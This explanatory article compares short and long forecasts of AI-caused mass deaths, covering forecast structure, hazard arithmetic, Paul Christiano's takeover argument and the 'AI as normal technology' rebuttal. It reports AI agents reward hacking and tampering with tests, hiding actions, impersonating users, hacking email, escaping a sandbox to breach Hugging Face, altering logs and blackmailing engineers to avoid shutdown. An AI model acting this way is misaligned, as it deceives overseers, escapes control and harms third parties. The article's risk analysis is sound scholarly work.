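# When could AI systems start killing people? Five-year and fifteen-year forecasts compared

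## What a date for AI-caused deaths does and does not say

Researchers, company executives and critics of the technology industry publish forecasts of whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will kill people in large numbers. Some forecasts are about a single disaster with dozens of victims, while others are about human extinction. Some informed people expect such deaths in the next few years, others in ten or twenty years, and others much later or never.

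In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within 20 years at 20%. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, citing Business Insider, reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, expects AI to worsen grave dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction.

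"Five years" and "fifteen years" are convenient labels for two groups of forecasts like these, rather than references to two famous predictions. One person's forecasts can fall into both groups, as Hinton's do. The groups differ partly because people disagree, but a good deal of the difference comes from people answering different questions.

### The five parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has an event, a threshold, a window, a probability and any conditions. Here is an invented example: "There is a 10% chance that an attack planned with an AI system's help kills at least one million people before 2032, provided governments pass no new rules." The event is an AI-assisted attack. The threshold, meaning the smallest harm that counts, is one million deaths. The window runs to the end of 2031, and the probability is 10%. The proviso about new rules makes this a conditional forecast, meaning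 it applies only if governments pass none.

An AI-caused death event is one in which the deaths would not have happened without an AI system's action or the help it gave a person. If a poisoner asks a chatbot for a fact already printed on the bottle's label, the death does not count.

Few public statements have all five parts. Fortune (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", with no date and no account of what would qualify. In 2023 Christiano spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI systems reach human-level ability, as reported in The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*. That forecast has a condition and a probability but no time window. His 50% forecast of 2026 has a different condition, that developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can, and he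 said he hoped the real figure was much lower.

Turning a conditional forecast into an overall one requires estimating how likely the condition is. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of takeover if companies race at full speed, a 10% chance if they do not, and a 30% chance that they race. The overall figure is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%. A headline that reported only the 50% would more than double this person's overall estimate.

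Death thresholds are easier to handle because any event that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones. Anyone who gives human extinction a 10% chance within ten years must therefore give a million deaths at least a 10% chance over the same period, and probably more. But a person can expect a mass-casualty attack by 2031 and still think extinction is close to impossible.

Later reports can also attach a forecast to a different event. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years off or more. In September 2026, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, said he had shortened his estimate from 30–50 years to 10–20 and then to ten or fewer. It presented all of these as dates for the catastrophe, although the 30–50 year figure had been his estimate for AI smarter than people.

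### Four kinds of event

AI systems could kill people in at least four ways, and each has its own timetable.

An accident can kill people without anyone intending harm, for example when an AI system that runs a chemical plant or sets drug doses fails. In human misuse, a person wants to kill people and an AI system provides help that the attack needed to succeed. In military use, armed forces kill people with AI systems that may be working exactly as designed. In a takeover, AI systems cause harm in pursuit of their own goals.

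Even modest software can cause a fatal accident if someone puts it in charge of something dangerous. Military deaths depend on wars and on how much decision-making commanders hand over to AI. Misuse requires a capable system and a determined person or group, while takeover requires systems that can overpower human institutions. A forecaster who counts all four will reach an earlier date than one who counts only takeover, even if they agree on every fact about AI. If the threshold is one death, AI systems may already have reached it.

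The terms are ambiguous. When Christiano told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", he meant an AI takeover, not a malfunction such as a faulty dosing machine. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but this allows for a takeover that most people survive.

"Loss of control", the term most common in laws and company policies, is no more settled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared the definitions in two documents that each came out of broad consultation, the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the definitions differ in the outcomes they cover and in how soon to expect them. Under the report's definition, people have no clear path to regaining control, which the code's definition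 does not necessarily imply. The outcome of a bet on "loss of control by 2030" could therefore depend on which definition the bettors had chosen, even if they agreed on what happened in a 2029 incident.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting loss-of-control events by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation" covers limited harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may be very difficult or expensive. "Strict" loss of control is the permanent worst case, such as extinction. Under this scheme, the trigger can be either misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a malfunction, so an ordinary accident could in principle end as badly as a takeover.

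### Possible, serious, probable

Even with the event fixed, a date can mark three quite different moments.

The earliest date is when the danger becomes possible. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. Society could enter that state in 2028 without anyone dying as a result for decades.

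A date can also mark when the risk becomes serious enough that a sensible person would act on it. Hinton's numbers are of this kind. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to give a sensible one. A month later, in a Guardian interview summarised in DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, he denied that he was predicting anything and said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the number to a 10% chance that a car will roll over. A sensible person would refuse to get in that car, even though it would probably arrive safely.

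The strongest kind of claim is that the event will probably have happened by the date. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made such a claim in October 2026. Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Business Today, *‘AI could end humanity in...’*). If humanity is doing well in 2036, that will be evidence against Soares's forecast but only weak evidence against Hinton's, since Hinton put the chance of survival at nine in ten.

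News reports often blur these moments. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with him and put the chance at greater than 10% within the next decade, a window several years longer than Coxon's. Christiano's forecast was distorted more. He had spoken of "meaningful risk" of a takeover in the next six to twelve months, with much of the risk coming later. 5-tv.ru, relaying the Daily Mail, ran the headline *ИИ начнет убивать людей в ближайшие шесть месяцев* ("AI will start killing people in the next six months"), which presented a possible takeover as certain killing.

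### From a yearly risk to a date

Some simple arithmetic shows how a short date and a long date can come from the same head. Let the annual hazard, *h*, be the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row, with the hazard constant, is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. What is left over is the cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time within the window:

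P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If the hazard is 5% a year, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, over five years and 53.7% over fifteen. Adding 5% fifteen times would give 75%, which is too high because each year's 5% applies only if the event has not already happened. The median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is about 13.5 years away, which comes from solving 0.95^*n* = 0.5.

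The same forecaster can honestly tell a newspaper that AI-caused deaths are "a serious risk within five years" and tell a colleague that they are "more likely than not within fifteen". Reporters could present these compatible statements as a disagreement between experts.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes the same point about AI progress in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. One camp stresses that AI could transform the world in just a few years, and the other replies that ten to twenty years is more likely. Ord holds that both statements are true on his own distribution, which gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years and a median date of 2038, roughly twelve years after he wrote. Those figures are close to the 5% example, but Ord is forecasting when AI could take over the world if it were misaligned and doubles the rate of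 scientific progress, not when it causes deaths.

Physicists and engineers have long made similar calculations for nuclear war. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, the physicist David Gross estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year, from which he calculates an "expected lifetime" of about 35 years. That figure is the median; the average wait at 2% a year is 50 years. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* uses the same calculation to describe the "half-life of humanity", the time by which there is a 50% chance that the species is extinct. But Gross's 2% is the chance of a nuclear war, which humanity might survive.

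Run backwards, the formula puts forecasts with different windows on one scale.

| Forecaster | Reported by | Event | Probability and window | Constant annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | NDTV | AI kills all humans | 10% in 10 years | 1.0% |
| Hinton | Digital Watch | Catastrophic outcome | 20% in 20 years | 1.1% |
| Hinton | Fortune | Human extinction | 10–20% in 30 years | 0.4–0.7% |
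| Soares | Business Today | Humanity gone | Over 50% in 10 years | Over 6.7% |
| Amodei | Fortune | Things go "really, really badly" | 25%, no window | Cannot be worked out |

Assuming the risk is the same every year, Hinton's estimates of 10% in ten years and 20% in twenty imply almost the same yearly risk, so the higher figure need not mean he changed his mind. Under the same assumption, the yearly risks implied by Hinton's and Soares's estimates still differ by a factor of more than six.

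Assuming a constant hazard simplifies the calculation. That may be reasonable for a volcano, but it is probably a bad assumption for AI, because the risk depends on what the systems can do, and that changes. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point a year to 15% in the fifteenth. The formula then needs a separate factor for each year, and the cumulative probability is 14.2% after five years and 71.8% after fifteen. Extrapolating from the five-year figure with a constant hazard would give only 36.8% after fifteen years and a median about 23 years away, when the true median is early in the twelfth year. A low probability for the next five years therefore does not guarantee a low one for the ten years after that.

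Doubt about whether the danger exists at all flattens the curve of cumulative probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 10% a year and that it is zero because the event is impossible. Her forecasts are 20.5% for five years and 39.7% for fifteen. Her total never reaches 50%, however long the period, so she has no median year. She could sincerely say both that the event may well happen within five years and that it may well never happen.

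### What is left to disagree about

Two forecasters may agree on the event, threshold, window and conditions, and on whether they mean "could" or "will", and still give very different forecasts. The most visible dispute is over the speed of AI progress. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, by Forethought's account, while Amodei wrote in early 2025 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. These are three different capabilities, but a disagreement of a decade or more would be hard to attribute to definitions.

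People who agree on how fast AI will advance can still disagree about whether its capabilities would lead to deaths. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, responds that the temperature, order and environment all have to be right and that the attempt would more likely fail. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord warns against confusing intelligence with capability. He argues that a brilliant system might still lack practical experience and other people's trust, and could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to match senior professionals, depending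 on the job. A delay at the long end of that range would be enough to move a forecast from the five-year group to the fifteen-year group, or beyond it.

A forecast also depends on the choice of past cases to reason from. Christiano says that no reference class, or set of comparable past events, could tell anyone whether the chance of takeover is 10% or 50%, and that every number is a subjective opinion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Martin Hellman, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about full-scale nuclear war, which has never happened either, takes a position in between. He grants that nobody can tell a risk of 1% a year from one of 2%, but holds that upper and lower bounds can be set. If the annual risk stays constant, raising it from 1% to 2% cuts the median time to a war from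 69 years to 34.

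## The case for mass deaths within about five years

Because no AI takeover has happened, Christiano bases his argument on how developers train AI systems, what the systems have begun to do as a result, and how soon far more capable ones might arrive. He presented it in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto that began on 9 November 2026.

The case for mass deaths within five years requires an AI takeover that happens soon and kills many people. The lectures are mostly about whether one will happen soon. Christiano would count a takeover as a disaster even if everyone lived, because people would no longer decide what happens on Earth.

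### Training for high scores

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, a person, program or other AI model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Christiano helped invent the version that uses people's ratings of chatbot answers.

An agent usually gets a high score by doing the job, but it can also get one by cheating. If it has to make a program pass its tests, for example, it can fix the program or tamper with the tests. If the grader cannot distinguish the two, training reinforces both. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, quotes Hinton making the same point at the lectures, that a system producing answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended.

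Developers can penalise AI systems only for the cheating that a grader catches, and Christiano says that penalised agents sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Tests also become less informative. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports the expert's warning that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

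Cheating could easily lead to seeking power, because extra computers, control of the grader and freedom from interference would help an agent score well on almost any hard task. Researchers long treated this as a theoretical worry, but Christiano (2026) wrote in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that recent incidents suggest it is no longer only theoretical.

One of Field's examples comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In his account, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. The project's maintainer was an obstacle. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

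### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also tampered with logs and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the evaluation, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided the work among themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

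The models were trying to get a good mark. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Christiano's explanation that they thought Hugging Face might have some useful information.

Christiano takes no comfort in the pettiness of the motive, because a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. In the introduction to Christiano's published lectures, the host names two things that were missing. The agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The Claude agent in the British test did treat one person as an obstacle, but only to get its code accepted, and it too showed no ambition to take over.

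The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate on something their developer was trying to prevent, and that a sandbox at a leading company can fail. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents could cause mass deaths, because they attacked computer systems run by two companies, and it is hard to infer how a similar group would do against a police force or an army.

Christiano replies that the next swarm will be more capable. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary that largely shares his worries, thezvi highlights his claim that humanity might struggle to recover from such an incident with a far stronger model, and suspects that many people do not believe it. The argument for this claim is that if a task is hard enough, the surest way for an agent to get a high score is to seize the grading process. The developers will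 want it back, so the agent has to hide the seizure or defend it, perhaps by compromising the whole company. It may then need to guard against everyone outside the company who could interfere.

The same commentary lists ways this chain of events could stop. The agent might stop once it had collected its reward, or not start because of the risk. People might notice before the damage became irreversible or too expensive to undo. People did notice in July, and according to Fakti, OpenAI has since changed how it tests and protects its agents.

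### Why it could happen soon

If AI systems stayed about as capable as they are now, there might be more break-ins like July's but never a takeover. Christiano sees the risk as urgent because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Whether automated AI research speeds up depends partly on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose, in a simplified case, that each time AI algorithms double in efficiency, the amount of automated research labour also doubles. If each doubling in efficiency requires less than twice as much work as the last, it takes less time. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one requires 1.6 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 3.2 months and the third about 2.6. If each doubling requires more than twice as much work, it takes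 longer than the last. Shortages of computing power, which this example ignores, would also slow progress.

Nobody knows whether the feedback would be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and limits on computing power. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks it suggests that the feedback might be. In that case, he wrote, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the decade or so since the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. He believes the result would be superintelligence, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything. He cites OpenAI's prediction that full automation might be possible within 18 months, and his own range is several months to several years.

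His main evidence comes from mathematics. He argued in the second lecture that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced the same way. According to BetaKit (2026), he granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but said the companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, whereas a new training method has to be tested in experiments that take time and hardware.

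He also says an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which measures AI capabilities, is consistent with the pace of AI progress roughly doubling over six to twelve months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists a METR assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic from 5 November, four days before the first lecture. Outsiders cannot check the company data behind METR's judgement, and Christiano complained that firms hold most of the important information. The finding did not surprise thezvi, because it matched public trends and what company employees had been saying.

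According to Infobae, Christiano told the audience on 10 November that he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, based on low-confidence data. He expects AI progress to slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will in the next four years, by which time there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything if progress continues as it has since 2018.

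### Why the fixes might come too late

Systems like these would need some way to overpower governments. The second lecture covers several possible ways, including hacking, persuasion and politics, drones and robots, and new weapons. Whether any of these would also kill large numbers of people depends on the physical world as much as on software.

Despite the usual objection that people could switch the systems off, Christiano expects them to disagree about whether to do so. Gibbs reports his argument that an AI system could recruit human allies, play rival groups off against one another and confuse people about what was happening. Ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company was causing the trouble. Any country or business that gave up its AI systems would also fall behind those that kept them.

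The outcome then depends on whether researchers can make the systems trustworthy first. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while their own capabilities are increasing rapidly. But Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

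Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member wants AI developers to slow down now to buy time. He worries that weak security could make a later pause useless. If a company built a dangerous system and stopped to make it safe, a rival could steal the system, or the methods for building it, and race ahead. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems. He thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until security is better, which would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share this view.

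This argument depends more on the order of events than on any single date. If reliable methods of control are developed before superintelligence, the same training problems cause some expensive incidents but no takeover. Christiano gives a short window because he thinks superintelligence could come within a year or so and doubts that these methods will be ready by then.

### Christiano's numbers

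Christiano regards any such number as subjective, but he has given several, for different events and under different conditions.

| Date in 2026 and source | Event | Window | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% | None |
| 9 September, Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% | None |
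| 9 November, Christiano | AI takeover | 3 years | "High risk" | None |
| 9 November, Christiano | AI takeover | Not stated | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| 16 November, Patel | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None |
| 16 November, Patel | AI takeover | 1 year | "Significantly more" than 10% | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
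| 16 November, Patel | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | About 1 in 3 | Development does not slow |

The September figures come from a footnote to his statement on joining the board, and they imply a rising annual hazard. A constant 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96^3), but he said 15%. To reach 15%, the hazard has to average about 5.9% in the second and third years. If it stayed at 5.9% for two more years, the five-year total would be about 25%, but this is an extrapolation, since he gave no figure beyond three years.

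It is harder to say how far he moved between September and November. Constantin's headline reported his "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" as "about 10%", and thezvi put it above 10%, reasoning that developers will probably not slow down. But his September estimate of 4% already fits the quoted words if we compare ratios, because 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. The better evidence that he had become more worried is his revised estimate for sustained acceleration and his remark to Patel that a hypothetical risk had become a severe one, even over the next six to twelve months.

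Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, applies the coin-flip estimate to the next three years, but in the lecture it had no time limit. An even chance within three years would mean an annual risk of 20.6%, about five times the figure Christiano gave in September for the coming year.

His conditional figures are consistent with each other. If superintelligence built in a hurry leads to takeover half the time, a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year implies about a 17% chance of takeover, which fits "significantly more" than 10% for a year at full speed.

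None of the numbers in the table is a forecast of deaths. In his September statement, he adds only that "most people could die" if developers permanently lost control of superintelligence. If, as an illustration, half of all takeovers led to mass deaths, the extrapolated 25% chance of takeover over five years would imply about a 12% chance of mass deaths.

His remark that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room comes closest to a forecast of deaths. It implies that AI has roughly a one in five chance or more of killing a typical listener. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so if AI killed one fifth of people, cancer would kill a quarter of the remaining four fifths, which is also one fifth. But the remark covers the rest of the listener's life, so it could be true even if no such accident happened in the next five years.

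Christiano used to expect events to move more slowly. The notes to an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, describe his timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. They do not define the event, but it seems to be the arrival of very powerful AI, since the interview discusses takeover separately. In November he told Patel that the most obvious error in his past predictions was that things had moved much faster than he expected. His view of the danger has changed less. In 2023 he already gave even odds of doom once AI reached human level, and thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

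### Other short forecasts

Hinton introduced Christiano at the lectures and has publicly credited him with making him think less time is left. Freedom Bunker quotes Hinton as saying that he had been scaring people by telling them AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that Christiano now tells him "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". Hinton was talking about when AI might outsmart people, so the 18 months is not a forecast of when it might kill them.

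If the risk is constant over time, Hinton's estimates of 10% in ten years and 20% in twenty both imply about 5% over five years, so he fits only weakly, if at all, in the five-year group. According to Digital Watch's summary of his July 2025 interview, his reasons for worry include companies developing AI too fast and with too little regulation, and language models already showing alarming behaviour, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. He also says there is still time to act.

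Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance within ten years. At a constant annual risk, that is about 4% a year, or 18% over five years and 46% over fifteen. Nikola Jurkovic, another researcher, gives about even odds by the end of 2030 if there is no slowdown. Counted from the end of 2026, that is about 16% a year, but because it assumes no slowdown, it is more comparable to Christiano's coin flip than to Christiano's 15%. Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance above 10% within a decade, which is above 5% within five years at a constant annual risk. These forecasts may not all cover the same event, so they may not be directly comparable.

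A roughly 5% to 25% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable for almost any other technology, but it still means a catastrophe in that period is less likely than not. Of the forecasts in this section, only Jurkovic's reaches 50% within five years, and it assumes that nobody slows down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known description of how such a catastrophe could unfold. Its events follow much the same order as in Christiano's lectures. An AI company automates its own research, progress speeds up, and during 2027 the company finds evidence that its newest system is pursuing goals of its own. The scenario then has two possible endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and in 2030 AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, adds oversight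 and builds systems that people can control.

*AI 2027* counts as a five-year forecast because its first ending puts the deaths about five years after publication. The scenario has many steps, and a detailed story is always less probable than its outline. If each of ten steps had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 35% chance. But other routes could lead to the same ending, so a missed step does little to rule it out.

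### A small circle with something to gain

Freedom Bunker reports that Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, has said a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". Christiano would not dispute much of that, since he has said he has no quantitative model. But the lack of a model is equally a problem for anyone who puts the risk near zero. Without one, it is better to examine the steps of the argument than the percentage, and some of those steps can be tested. For example, developers can check whether penalties for cheating produce honest agents or sneakier ones, and whether automated research is speeding up.

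A more damaging objection is that the forecasters are not independent of one another. Hinton co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which organises the lectures named after him. He invited Christiano's audience to take the warning seriously, then took Christiano's timeline to a meeting of European leaders in Dublin. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version, has followed Christiano's work for more than a decade and urges listeners to look for jobs that address the problem. The group also shares funders. University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced a gift of US$700,000 for Hinton's safety work from Good Ventures, a foundation that has worked closely with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy advertised jobs in the notes to Patel's earlier interview with Christiano.

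If *n* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation in this group, but it is unlikely to be low when one member openly takes his dates from another. Hinton's 18-month figure should add almost nothing to the confidence of someone who has already taken Christiano's view into account.

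Agreement among people who share sources is less impressive, but the overlap doesn't show that their view is wrong, and some of the evidence comes from outside their circle. OpenAI itself disclosed the July break-in, even though doing so was embarrassing. A British government institute ran the test in which the Claude agent deceived a maintainer. OpenAI's prediction about automated research is weaker support, because a company raising money has reasons to sound close to a breakthrough.

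The last objection is that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise funds. Infobae relays this point from Gizmodo, which thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Donors may well give more to a group that warns of disaster in three years than in thirty. Also, people who think the danger is remote seldom make a career of AI safety, so a sample of safety researchers will lean towards alarm even if all of them are honest.

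The charge fits Christiano poorly. He sits on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, yet says publicly that OpenAI should stop some of its most valuable research. In September he volunteered an overall figure of 15% over three years, though he could have cited a more frightening conditional one. He was also running the same nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when he gave modest timelines in his earlier interview. If he wanted donations, he had a reason to sound urgent then too.

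## The case for fifteen years or more, or for no such catastrophe

Christiano's forecast requires AI systems to become far more capable within a few years and then to turn that capability into power over people. People who expect a longer wait doubt one or both of these steps. They have four main arguments: organisations adopt AI slowly, AI systems still lack important abilities, physical constraints slow them down, and societies learn from small disasters before large ones happen. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

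### Later, or not at all

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the fullest case for a long timeline in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society over decades and think people can stay in control of it. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probability or date for any catastrophe. It also leaves out military AI, so its argument doesn't cover deaths in war.

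Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because research could show that the danger does not exist. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether the asteroid was on course. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to show that the true risk is zero. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misalignment may have no median year for the catastrophe, rather than a later one.

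Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the fear of extinction outright. Marcus doubts only near-term extinction, so he could consistently expect AI-assisted attacks to kill thousands of people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a later date, but for AGI, meaning a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He told Patel in October 2025 that it was about a decade away.

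None of these statements is a fifteen-year forecast of mass deaths. Ord's and Erdil's medians are for when AI will reach certain capabilities. The closest and most explicit estimate is 20% in 20 years, from Hinton, who is trying to raise the alarm. At a constant annual risk, that comes to about 15% over fifteen years.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in invention does not change hospitals or power stations just as suddenly.

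They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

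Ordinary uses of new technology spread slowly too. Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they gained much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan on a similar gap within ChatGPT. According to Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users had been using its more advanced reasoning models on a given day.

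Surveys also show this distinction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. The 2116 date is 48 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before, so it is poor evidence for any particular length of delay.

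If the adoption argument is right, then in the next five years hospitals, power companies and chemical plants will hand dangerous decisions to AI slowly and only after much testing. Accidents may kill people, but not on a vast scale. Rapid adoption there without close supervision would be evidence against the argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption a key thing to watch.

Slow adoption is not a reason to discount AI-assisted attacks, because attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they say that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability and on how well society prepares.

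The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in the 2025 essay, which locates the risks of AI mainly in deployment rather than development and argues that a system will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI's agents were still undergoing tests, and according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), they reached Hugging Face's networks without anyone's knowledge or approval. The July agents were also effective enough to break into a company, although the essay had predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

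According to the same commentary, the models never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure and kept running on its computers, so the company could still shut them down. The episode undercuts the claim that AI systems cannot become dangerous before adoption, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people can keep control.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the reasoning itself. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A sudden change could still follow a gradual start, and Narayanan now explicitly allows for one. O'Reilly had quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual slow pattern. Narayanan (2026) is more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, from July. He defends the framework "unless and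 until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

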